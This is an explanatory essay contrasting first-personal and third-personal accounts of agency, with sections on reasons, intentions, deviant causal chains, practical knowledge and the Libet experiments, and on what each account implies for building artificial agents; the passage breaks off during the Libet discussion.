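# First-personal and third-personal views of agency, and what each implies for building artificial agents

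## Two accounts of what an agent is

In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is something that can act. People are the standard example, but many writers also count animals, and some count robots and computer programs. Part of the disagreement about machines comes from two accounts of what "agent" means. One defines an agent as a conscious being that originates its own deliberate actions. The other defines it as any system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. People usually qualify as agents on both accounts, but a machine may qualify on only one. This difference matters more now that developers describe so much of their software as "AI agents" or "agentic AI".

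A delivery robot in an office building is carrying a parcel to a room on the third floor when it comes to a corridor that the cleaners have closed. It stops, waits two minutes, then turns round and goes another way. Someone watching could easily explain this by saying that the robot wants to deliver the parcel and believes the corridor is shut. This short explanation also supports predictions. If somebody blocks the other corridor too, the robot will probably look for a third route, and once it has handed over the parcel it will stop looking.

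The engineer who wrote the robot's software can list what happened at the barrier: a scanner registered an obstacle, a timer ran out, and a route planner removed one corridor from its map and computed the next shortest path. It is hard to identify any of these steps as making a decision. A human courier at the same barrier knows what it is like to wonder whether to wait, and she can say what she is doing without observing herself. Attributing wants and beliefs to the robot predicts its route equally well whether or not it has any.

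### Actors and intentional systems

In 2014, Peter Millican and Michael Wooldridge distinguished agents as actors, "the originators of purposeful deliberate action", from agents as intentional systems, to which we attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires. They also asked what someone trying to build an autonomous artificial agent could learn from each account.

The first-personal view treats agents as actors and starts from the standpoint of the one who acts. It involves consciousness because people experience their own deliberate actions as conscious. The third-personal view treats agents as intentional systems and starts from the standpoint of an observer. Its criterion is how well the observer can predict the system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

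Each view has a history outside computer science. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) traces the popularity of "agentic" to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and exercise control over their surroundings, originating actions rather than merely reacting to outside forces. The term "intentional system" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1971 that we often predict complex systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. The adjective developers now apply to their products therefore developed alongside the first-personal view, but a common justification for using such language about machines comes from the third-personal view.

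### The vocabulary

Both views borrow from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they think and want. A belief represents how things are, as when a courier believes that a corridor is shut. A desire is directed at how things should be, as when the courier wants a parcel to reach its room. Deliberation is weighing options and reasons to decide what to do. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that guides conduct and limits further deliberation, so a courier who has decided to take the stairs stops considering the lift.

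Philosophers used to analyse an intention as a suitable desire and a suitable belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, many now think this analysis is incomplete because intentions play a distinct role in long-term planning and in starting and guiding actions.

In a very broad sense of "action", anything that causes a change acts on something, as acid acts on metal, and agents are everywhere. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. Suppose you turn on a light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. You didn't alert him intentionally, but it is still something you did, because you did it by intentionally turning on the light. On this standard conception, every action either is intentional under some description or derives from something intentional, and an agent is a being that can act intentionally. The delivery robot's turning round therefore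 counts as an action only if the robot can do something intentionally, which was the point in dispute.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network that generates text) that other software runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can carry out tasks. For example, it might search for a flight, read the results, fill in a form and check whether the booking went through.

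### The definition in AI textbooks

AI has its own, much less demanding definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it. Botti reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook treats this interaction as the fundamental concept of AI and defines the field as the study of intelligent agents. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings described AI as the field that aims to construct agents.

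A thermostat fits the bare definition because it senses the temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heater on or off. Computer scientists who don't want to count such systems as intelligent agents add further properties. According to Botti, these are usually autonomy (working without direct human intervention), reactivity (responding in time to changes), proactivity (taking the initiative towards a goal) and social ability (dealing with other agents or with people). All four describe what a system does, and the list does not include consciousness.

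Course material uses the vocabulary of agency in an undemanding sense. *Intelligent Agents* (Payne, 2013) defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet the objectives delegated to it, and adds that it "has to decide when to perform an action". "Decide" here need only mean that the program selects an output. The accompanying diagram has sensors on one side, effectors (the parts that change the environment) on the other, and a question mark between them. Botti uses a similar diagram and explains that the question mark stands for whatever technique the designer uses to get from perceptions to actions.

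Because of that gap, the textbook definition commits its user to neither view. A conscious deliberator could fill the gap, and so could a few lines of code. The definition also doesn't require that anyone be able to predict the system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A program that reads a sensor and then moves a motor at random perceives and acts in the thin sense, but attributing beliefs or desires to it would not help an observer predict its next move.

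An engineer who calls a program an agent may be claiming very little, but listeners can easily take the claim to mean much more. Wong (2024) finds it odd that AI researchers seem far more cautious about attributing genuine intelligence or understanding to AI than about attributing agency to it. Wong suspects that this is a historical accident, and that researchers became wary of the first kind of claim but not the second because of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which attacks the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. Wong thinks the underlying problems are fairly similar.

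### What an agent is, how to tell, and how to build one

It helps to separate the questions of what an agent is, how to tell that something is an agent, and how to build one, because discussions often mix them up. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that a panel at a May 2026 symposium on agency, held by the Canadian AI research consortium IVADO, had to answer whether consciousness is necessary for agency or behavioural properties are sufficient. The question leaves out a third option, since someone can hold that only conscious beings are agents and also that behaviour is the best available evidence of consciousness. That person answers the question of what an agent is with consciousness, and the question of how to tell with behaviour.

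On the third-personal view, what makes something an agent is nearly the same as how we can tell that it is one. If it is right to attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so yields successful predictions, then testing those predictions also tests for agency, and there is no further fact to find. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay, applies this to AI, arguing that we should ask how useful it is to treat future systems as agents rather than whether they will "be agents". On the first-personal view, the two are very different, because a person can exercise agency without showing it. For example, a woman lying awake at night can decide to leave her job without anyone else in the house being able to tell.

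The third-personal view gives a builder a test for the finished machine, but no plan for its internal design. A neural network might pass, and so might a very large table of rules or a BDI architecture, which is a program design with explicit data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, a program has beliefs only if its behaviour supports attributing them to it, even if a programmer named one of its data structures "beliefs". The first-personal view describes what the builder would have to produce, a conscious originator of deliberate action, but provides neither a construction method nor an agreed test of success.

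### Where the two views give different answers

Most people think first of a system that the third-personal view counts as an agent and the first-personal view does not. At the symposium, Patricia Gautrin, who works on AI ethics, used the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experience at all. An observer would attribute the same beliefs and desires to the zombie as to the person, and the same predictions would work for both. If agency requires phenomenal consciousness, the zombie is not an agent, and Gautrin noted that even highly sophisticated AI systems may then remain excluded from genuine moral agency. Some philosophers doubt that zombies are possible even in principle, but the delivery robot can be used to illustrate the same point for anyone who grants that it has no experience.

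It is harder to find the reverse case, a conscious originator whose actions can't be predicted from their beliefs and desires. The closest view in the literature is one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe, among others. They hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. On their view, reasons may influence what people do, even decisively, but the source of agency is the power to initiate action. An observer who knew all of such a person's beliefs and desires could not use them to predict the spontaneous act, although the person really did originate it.

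Other philosophers dispute this view, and it fits the first-personal view only in part, since an act done for no reason is hardly a deliberate one. That problem doesn't arise for someone who has two job offers, finds the reasons evenly balanced after a week of thought, and takes one. She deliberated and decided, but an observer who knew her beliefs and desires could predict only that she would accept an offer, not which one. Still, her case separates the two views on only a single choice, and her friends can foresee most of the rest of her week quite well, whereas the zombie's case separates them over its whole life. It is difficult even to describe a being that consciously originated all its actions and never did anything that its beliefs and desires would lead one to expect.

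### Levels instead of yes or no

Some philosophers respond by distinguishing grades of agency instead of asking whether something is an agent or not. One reason is that, as Pacherie observes, philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. In 2012 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already distinguished unconscious or involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human agents.

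Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, brought a scheme of this kind to the IVADO symposium. As Facal reports it, Sebo separates three levels:

- Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy.
- Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent can represent the world and pursue the outcomes it prefers.
- Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult humans, adds higher-order reflection, self-assessment and the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons.

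Sebo separated minimal agency from intentional and rational agency partly for moral reasons. Minimal agency covers a wide range of living things, while questions of moral status and responsibility are tied more closely to intentional and rational agency. He advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans. Another speaker, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, objected that AI agents pursue goals assigned by others, whereas agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends. Sebo's warning is relevant here because biology and upbringing shape human goals too, so outside influence on a system's goals is not enough, without further argument, to disqualify it as an agent.

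Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, go further and replace the single ladder with a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts up when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them "some title to being an agent", provided that one remembers the limits of its profile. A profile describes machines better than a ladder does, because a machine may be strong in planning and weak in learning, or the reverse, and so have no obvious rung.

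Sebo's levels only partly settle what kind of agent the delivery robot is. It plausibly has minimal agency, and it plainly lacks rational agency, since it cannot ask itself whether delivering parcels is worth doing. Whether it has intentional agency, the middle level, is harder to say. It stores a map on which the corridor is marked as shut, and whether that amounts to a belief depends on what one thinks beliefs are. If attributing beliefs to the robot requires only that doing so successfully predicts what it does, the robot has beliefs. On the standard causal theory of action, an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way, and most defenders of that theory also require the agent to have the right internal states with the right contents. Donald Davidson, who laid the groundwork for the theory, thought that having beliefs required language, which would exclude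 both the robot and dogs. The disagreement over whether agency depends on observers' predictions or on inner facts therefore recurs at the level of intentional agency. None of Sebo's three definitions mentions consciousness, so even if a machine revised its own desires in the light of reasons, a defender of the first-personal view could still ask whether it experienced anything while doing so.

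## Acting for reasons, from the agent's own standpoint

On the first-personal view, the human courier at the closed corridor acts for reasons, which the robot may not do at all. She wants the parcel to reach its room before noon, and she notices that the stairs also go there. Because the parcel is heavy, she considers waiting for the cleaners, but she decides on the stairs and from then on intends to take them. As she climbs, she knows what she is doing.

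A person who acts after deliberating has reasons, makes a decision, forms an intention, moves her body and knows what she is doing. Many actions lack some of these parts, since people wave to a friend or change gear without deliberating first. Philosophers disagree about each part, and about whether an account of all of them still leaves out the person who acts.

### Reasons

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that when people act for a reason, a pair of mental states explains what they do. They have a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, meaning that they favour such actions, whether out of principle or on a whim, and they believe that what they are doing is an action of that kind. A courier who climbs the stairs with a parcel, for example, is in favour of getting it upstairs and believes that climbing the stairs will do that. People can have a pro attitude towards an action without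 thinking it worth doing. In Davidson's example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and if he gives in one day, the yen explains why he drinks it.

Davidson also claimed that this pair of states causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, but he may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, so either desire would make sense of the trip. Suppose he went for the haircut and not for the soda. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not.

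Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein had denied that reasons could be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn without wanting or intending to signal one. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events and don't stop one event from causing another. For example, nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sunlight and the burnt skin are still separate. Most philosophers now think Melden's argument fails.

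A minority of philosophers still holds that reasons explain actions without causing them. They say that explaining an action by a reason means naming its goal, and that the real reason is the one without which the agent would have acted differently. Suppose Mary would have eaten the asparagus even if it had tasted bland, but not if it had been unhealthy. Then she ate it because it was healthy, not because it was delicious. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still ask what makes such claims about Mary true, if not the causes of her behaviour.

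### Deliberation and decision

Reasons often conflict. Davidson's example is a poisonous sweet. If "eating something sweet is desirable" and "eating poison is undesirable" were both laws without exceptions, anyone who accepted them would have to call eating the sweet both desirable and undesirable. He concluded that a single reason supports only the qualified judgement that an action is good in so far as it has some feature. To act, a person needs a further, "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable. No single reason entails this judgement, but deliberation is one way to reach it.

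People don't always reason from the reasons they have. A person may want something and believe that there is a best way to get it, yet never put the two together. The builder of an artificial agent therefore has to give it a way to combine its beliefs and desires as well as store them. This combining need not be conscious. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) found something absurd in setting out practical reasoning in full. She thought its steps describe an order among the things a person does and wants, which the person need not go through mentally.

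Deciding raises a puzzle for the causal theory. If deciding to take the stairs is an action, it must be intentional under some description. But the courier can hardly have intended to decide to take the stairs, because by then she would already have decided. Alfred Mele's solution, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that she intends only to settle the question. She therefore decides intentionally, even though she did not intend in advance to decide on the stairs. Pamela Hieronymi thinks instead that people settle a question by forming a view of things, and that this is a different kind of control from the voluntary control they have over their limbs.

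On either account, deciding settles an open question. This description doesn't require the decider to be aware of settling it, and neuroscientists have tried to measure whether people become aware of deciding to move early enough for that awareness to start the movement.

### Intentions as commitments

Davidson at first thought that to speak of intentions was just to redescribe actions in terms of the agent's beliefs and pro attitudes. He changed his mind because of intentions for the future. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, for example, and then there is no action yet to redescribe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). By 1978 he identified such an intention with an all-out judgement that an action of a certain kind is desirable, given what the person now believes about the future.

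Michael Bratman gave intentions a larger role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A desire only inclines someone towards an action. You may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but still not go to one until you intend to. An intention settles whether to act, and Bratman thought it does so as part of a plan.

Plans are usually partial. The courier may plan in the morning to deliver the parcel before noon without choosing a route, which she then has to work out later. Her plan also narrows her options, since she can ignore any that are incompatible with a delivery before noon, such as an early lunch across town. The plan is stable too, in that she doesn't reconsider whether to deliver the parcel unless something important changes. Bratman values this stability because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their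 own later selves. Someone who reopened every question at every moment would get little done, but some reconsideration is necessary, for example when a corridor on the planned route is closed.

It may seem odd that merely forming an intention could make it rational to ignore options one would otherwise consider. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, takes up a condition he credits to David Gauthier, on which restricting later deliberation is rational if the person expects her life to go better that way than if she had made no commitment. Davidson, by contrast, compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable now, and he saw no general reason to act on it if one's view of the situation turned out to be wrong. Software designers followed Bratman, whose theory gave stored intentions a function that stored desires could not serve.

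Michael Thompson denies that an intention is a mental state. He thinks that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. This fits the way people say on Monday, "I'm visiting the zoo on Thursday." Negative intentions are a problem for his view. Someone walking home may intend not to be hit by a car, but it is hard to name the action she is already on her way to completing.

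### Movement, and the climber who lets go

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise your arm. On Davidson's theory, what is left over is a causal history, because an action is a bodily movement caused by the agent's reasons. He wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that "the rest is up to nature". The movement's effects only provide further ways to describe the action.

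Davidson also found the best-known problem with this theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He has a reason to let go, and the reason causes his hand to open, so under the simple theory he lets go intentionally. But he never chooses to let go, and it is more accurate to say that it happens to him. An action is therefore intentional only if the reasons cause the movement in the right way. Philosophers call cases in which they don't "deviant causal chains".

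An extra mental step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the theory required the climber's belief and want to cause a further want, to loosen his grip right now. That want could unnerve him too, and so could an intention to let go. In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill attributes the problem to the climber's awareness of the act he is contemplating, because that awareness is the immediate cause of his letting go.

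A machine could go wrong in the same way. Storing the goal "go to the third floor" might overload the delivery robot's memory, and the fault might happen to send the robot rolling into the lift. The goal would have caused a movement that suits it, but nobody would say that the robot was carrying out the goal.

Deviance can also occur outside the body. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman acted and got the result he wanted, but he did not kill his enemy intentionally. It seems easy to exclude this case by requiring events to roughly follow the agent's plan, because his plan did not include a stampede. The climber's case is harder to exclude, because his plan, if he had one, would simply have been to open his hand.

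One common proposal is that the agent's movements must be sensitive to what the task requires. If the rope had been stickier, a climber letting go on purpose would have adjusted how he opened his hand, but the unnerved climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt similarly held that a movement counts as an action because the agent guides it as it happens, not because of what came before it.

Mele and Paul Moser combined several such ideas in 1994. In simplified form, they held that a person does something intentionally if and only if:

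1. she does it, and her doing it is an action;
2. in doing it she follows, and so is guided by, a plan that is part of her intention;
3. either the way it comes about is close to what her evidence made most likely, or she is exercising a reliable skill in doing it that way;
4. her route is a predictably reliable way of succeeding in the circumstances, and its reliability depends on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

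The climber fails the second condition because no plan guides his hand. The gunman fails the third because he had no reason to expect pigs and no skill in using them. Mele and Moser devised stranger cases to show why evidence matters. In one, Ann hands out admission slips without looking, giving men blue ones from her left pocket and women red ones from her right. One slip in the left pocket is white litmus paper that turns blue at the touch of a bare hand. Ann wears gloves, so the slip stays white until she gives it to Harry and it turns blue in his hand. He ends up with the right slip, but in a way so far from anything Ann's evidence suggested that her success is a coincidence.

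Mele and Moser's fourth condition deals with luck. Mike wins $20 if he rolls anything except a double six with two fair dice, and he rolls a seven. His chance of winning was 35 in 36, but he had no control over which sides landed face up, so Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally rolled a winning number. Control is hard to define, however. It can't simply mean the ability to improve one's odds, since a man who sets off a bomb with a fixed 92 per cent chance of killing his victim surely kills him intentionally if the bomb works. Quillien's *Luck and Intentional Action* proposes that people judge how strongly the agent's desire caused the outcome. When chance decides the result, they see the desire as a weak cause and are less inclined to call the action intentional.

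Mele and Moser's repair covers the known cases well, but it has two gaps. The first condition assumes we already know what an action is, so their analysis distinguishes intentional actions from other actions without explaining what makes a movement an action. Their full wording also uses "suitably" at several points, and a critic can ask what counts as suitable. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause actions. An engineer has less need for a definition without exceptions, because she can build a controller that compares movements with a plan and corrects them, and test whether it does so.

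### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. A person rejects the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that" or that the movement was involuntary. A person who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question and reports only that there was nothing further to say. Anscombe denied that an intentional action has some extra feature when a person performs it, so she would not have looked for Wittgenstein's remainder among the causes of the movement.

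Her main example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* quotes, is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes better men will replace them. Suppose the man at the pump is in on the plan. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping. He is pumping to refill the water supply, and he is refilling it to poison the inhabitants. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and the action is intentional under all of them. If he is also tapping out a rhythm without knowing it, he does that unintentionally, like the person who alerted the burglar.

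Now suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe thought this answer does not mark the poisoning as intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, a man who is paid to pump and keeps pumping after he learns of the poison is poisoning the household intentionally, even though he doesn't intend to.

The man at the pump doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. People know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and Anscombe called this practical knowledge. She explained it by comparing two lists, an example that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* also discusses. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the basket contains coffee but the detective has written "tea",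 the detective should correct his list. If it is the shopper's list that says "tea", the shopper should change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, which is whether the list should be made to match the world or the world to match the list.

Practical knowledge resembles the shopper's list, which is why Anscombe, borrowing an older phrase, called it "the cause of what it understands". Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, defends her by making this practical role central to an agent's knowledge of her actions. On a common reading, the knowledge is a formal cause, meaning that it makes the action the kind of thing it is but does not move the body. A man who hands coins across a counter is paying his gas bill partly because he understands himself to be doing so.

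Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man presses hard on a page, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but doubts that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, but he doesn't know it. One reply is that he knows only his intention, or the movement of his hand. Anscombe rejected this reply, and Ozaltun argues in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that she never limited practical knowledge to anything less than what actually happens.

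She did see the difficulty. She imagined a man who directs a building project without seeing it, and asked how he could know what is being done if the workers don't carry out his orders. Her view may also be closer to Davidson's than this dispute suggests. Hunter argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that the two views are very similar, and Davidson did require people to know what they are doing under some description. The man with the carbon paper, for example, knows that he is writing. The two philosophers still disagree about how much an agent must know of what he is doing beyond moving his hand.

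### Deciding and predicting

"I'm going to miss the party" can be a prediction by someone stuck on a train or an expression of a decision by someone who would rather stay at home. Both speakers describe the same future, but Anscombe distinguished such statements by the justification the speaker could give. An ordinary prediction is justified by evidence, such as a train delay, while an expression of intention is justified by reasons for acting, such as preferring to stay at home. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* observes that this distinction still requires an explanation of what a reason for acting is, and that Anscombe's question "Why?" is meant to help provide one.

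Davidson illustrated the difference between the agent's standpoint and an observer's with a sailor who sees a squall coming, thinks it would be a shame to capsize, and believes that reefing the mainsail would prevent it. These are good reasons to reef the sail, but they are not in themselves evidence that he will. To predict that he will, an observer needs further premises about the sailor, for instance that he has noticed the squall and wants to stay upright. The sailor thinks about the weather and the boat, and needs no premises about himself.

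The difference between predicting a choice and making one is the core of the first-personal view. Suppose a woman has two job offers, and a friend who has known her for years predicts that she will choose the job near her sister. He may be right, and for him the question is then closed. If he tells her, she learns something about herself, but she still has to choose. She can ask whether living near her sister is worth the lower pay, and she may even take the other job to prove him wrong. She can't decide by working out what someone with her beliefs and desires is likely to do. From her standpoint, those beliefs and desires are mostly in the background, and she thinks about her sister, the pay and the work.

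*Action* reports that some philosophers, drawing on Immanuel Kant, conclude that the whole subject should start from this standpoint rather than from the search for causes. *What am I and What am I doing?* connects the standpoint with Anscombe's further claim that the word "I" does not refer to anything. If she was right, a person who says "I'm taking the stairs" has not first picked somebody out and then reported what that person is doing.

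David Velleman has blurred the contrast by arguing that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do, which tends to make itself true. Even so, the woman's belief would differ from the friend's, because she can adopt it without first having evidence for it. The contrast alone does not require consciousness. A chess program predicts its opponent's reply but selects its own next move without looking for evidence about what that move will be. Someone who thinks the program is still not an agent has to say what the woman's deliberation has that the program's search lacks, and experience is the obvious candidate.

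### What makes an action one's own

People sometimes act for reasons and afterwards feel that they had no part in the action. In a 1992 example from Velleman, a man meets an old friend to settle a small quarrel, loses his temper, and leaves angry. Later he realises that his old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened every remark he made. His mental states caused his behaviour and made sense of it, but it seems to him that the remarks came from his resentment rather than from him. Velleman concluded that the causal theory leaves the agent out.

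Velleman still wanted to explain agency by causes, so he looked for a motive that could play the agent's role. Frankfurt had suggested that people identify with a desire by wanting it to move them, but a person can step back from that second desire as well. Velleman proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back and assess this desire only by looking for reasons, and she is then already acting on it. The agent sides with one of several competing motives when this desire adds its force to that motive.

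Mele objected that a desire cannot be an agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thought Velleman had misdescribed the quarrel, since the angry man did take part in what he did, but defectively. In Mele's view, a theory of intentional action doesn't have to be a theory of action at its best.

Christine Korsgaard rejects the idea that some part of a person's psychology stands in for the person. *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts with someone who feels an impulse and asks whether to act on it. She can't answer by waiting to see which impulse is strongest, because then the impulse would produce the movement and it would merely happen in her. She has to adopt a principle about what counts as a reason. By acting on that principle she unifies herself, so that the action comes from her as a whole. Korsgaard thinks people make themselves into agents by acting on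 principles, so no finished agent exists before the action.

Korsgaard's account seems to excuse wrongdoers, because actions based on bad principles might not count as their own. She replies that a defective action is still an action, as a badly built house is still a house. Engineers could imitate Velleman's proposal more easily than hers, by adding a high-level process that checks an artificial agent's motives against reasons. It is less clear what it would take for a machine to regard a principle as its own.

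### Agent causation

Other philosophers think that Velleman's search for a motive was bound to fail because the cause of an action is the agent herself. In Roderick Chisholm's 1964 version, this causation does not reduce to causation by events or states inside her. Defenders can therefore say simply that the climber's nerves, rather than the climber himself, made his hand open. The agent is also an "originator" in a more literal sense on this view than on any other.

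C. D. Broad objected that if an action's cause is the agent herself, as a lasting thing, then the cause doesn't explain when the action happens. Ordinary causes help to explain when their effects occur because they occur at particular times themselves. A match lights at noon because someone struck it at noon. Suppose the courier stops at the barrier at 11:40 and sets off for the stairs at 11:42. She was there throughout the two minutes, so citing her as the cause doesn't explain why she set off at 11:42 and not at 11:41. A defender of agent causation may add that she had just looked at her watch, but then an event explains the timing, rather than the courier herself.

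Some defenders reply that causation by things is common in nature, as when acid dissolves metal. This makes agent causation less mysterious but doesn't answer Broad, because an event, somebody dropping the metal in, explains when it began to dissolve. Davidson added a dilemma. If the agent's causing her movement is a separate event, we can ask whether that event is also an action, and what makes it one. If it isn't separate, saying that she caused the movement adds nothing to saying that she made it. Most philosophers of action prefer causation by events. Agent causation would be hard for a builder to use anyway, because its defenders name a power without explaining how anything comes to have it.

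### What a builder would have to supply

A capacity is functional if it consists in how a state arises and what it leads to, so that a machine could have it whatever the machine was made of. To build an actor, someone would need to supply these capacities:

- Representing goals and ways of reaching them is functional.
- Weighing conflicting reasons and reaching a verdict is functional.
- Settling what to do, as opposed to predicting it, is functional on most accounts. Believers in agent causation would also require a power to originate actions that no arrangement of inner states provides.
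- Keeping to partial plans that filter options and resist reconsideration is functional.
- Guiding movements by a plan and correcting them on the way is functional.
- Knowing what one is doing without observing it is partly functional, since a machine could report what it is doing from its plan instead of its sensors. Whether such a report would express practical knowledge is open to dispute.
- Reviewing one's motives and standing behind some of them is functional as Velleman describes it. On Korsgaard's account it also takes a self that regards a principle as its own, which may require experience.
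- Experiencing one's deliberation and action requires phenomenal consciousness by definition. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines lack something else as well, the first-person perspective that she thought necessary for forming any intention.

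## Whether consciousness starts a deliberate action

If a conscious decision starts an action, it should come before the brain activity that sets the body moving. Neuroscientists have tried to time both, and in the best-known experiment the brain activity came first. Some people conclude that conscious decisions don't start actions. Whether they are right depends on what the early brain activity is and whether the movements in the experiment resemble the ones people deliberate about.

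### Habit and supervision

Much of what people do in a day needs no conscious decision at the time. *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) proposes a model of how people control such routine actions and when they also need deliberate attention.

Norman and Shallice called the stored routine for a practised action a schema. When someone sets off in a car, the schema for driving activates component schemas for steering, braking and overtaking, and these activate smaller ones, such as changing gear. Activated schemas then compete to control what the driver does. A schema's activation value rises when the situation matches its trigger conditions, as a red light does for braking, and falls when other schemas that need the same limbs or mental resources inhibit it. Once the value passes a threshold, the schema takes control until it reaches its goal or something stops it. This competition,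 which Norman and Shallice called contention scheduling, can run without the driver's attention.

The model also has a supervisory attentional system, which monitors what is going on and influences the choice of action only indirectly, by raising or lowering the activation of particular schemas. Norman and Shallice thought people need it when they must plan or decide, when something has gone wrong, when a task is new, badly learned, dangerous or technically difficult, and when they must resist a habit or temptation. The courier can climb the stairs on contention scheduling alone, but needs supervision to deal with the closed corridor. Supervision is slow and deals with one thing at a time, so it can make a practised movement less smooth.

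The model explains capture errors, a familiar kind of mistake in which a habit displaces a similar intended action. One man went to his garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his gardening boots. Another, in an example from William James, went to his bedroom to change for dinner and ended up ready for bed. Undressing is the first step of both routines, and without supervision the more practised one took over. Lapses of attention can also undo a decision not to act. One of the model's two authors resolved not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, and a moment later he had eaten it.

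Damage to the frontal lobes produces two seemingly opposite symptoms. Patients who have to switch rules in a card-sorting task tend to stick to the old rule even after the experimenter tells them they are wrong, but they are also unusually easy to distract. Norman and Shallice attributed both symptoms to a loss of supervision. Without it, a schema that is much stronger than the others keeps control, and when several are about equally strong, control passes easily from one to another.

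They identified will with the influence of the supervisory system, so an action can be more or less willed. Although they described supervised action as "deliberate conscious control", they set aside the question of how consciousness corresponds to the mechanisms in the model. The slips and the patients are good evidence that some actions need supervision, but they don't show that the supervision has to be conscious.

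### Timing the urge to move

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked students to watch a spot of light that circled a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand. After the first full circle, the students flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters also told them to let the urge "appear on its own at any time without any preplanning". After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

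Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. The team could not measure this shift reliably on a single trial, so they averaged the scalp recordings from 40 movements at a time, aligned to the start of muscle activity. The averages for five students were as follows.

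| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning ahead | about 1,000 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most spontaneous series | about 550 ms |
| Reported urge to move | about 200 ms |
| Reported awareness of actually moving | about 85 ms |

Even when the students had planned nothing, the readiness potential usually began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. The reports were not exact. On average, the students reported being aware of moving before the muscle had become active, and they timed a faint pulse to the hand about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this 50-millisecond error moves the urge to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap to about 400 milliseconds.

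On the traditional view, as Libet (1999) described it, the conscious will should appear before or with the readiness potential, and so command the brain to act. Haggard and Libet spelled out the inference that if a conscious intention comes later, it must be a consequence of brain activity rather than its cause. But an event can be both a consequence and a cause, as each falling domino is, so a late intention could still help cause the movement. To show that the intention plays no part in causing the movement, one would have to show that the brain had already determined whether the movement would happen when the readiness potential began.

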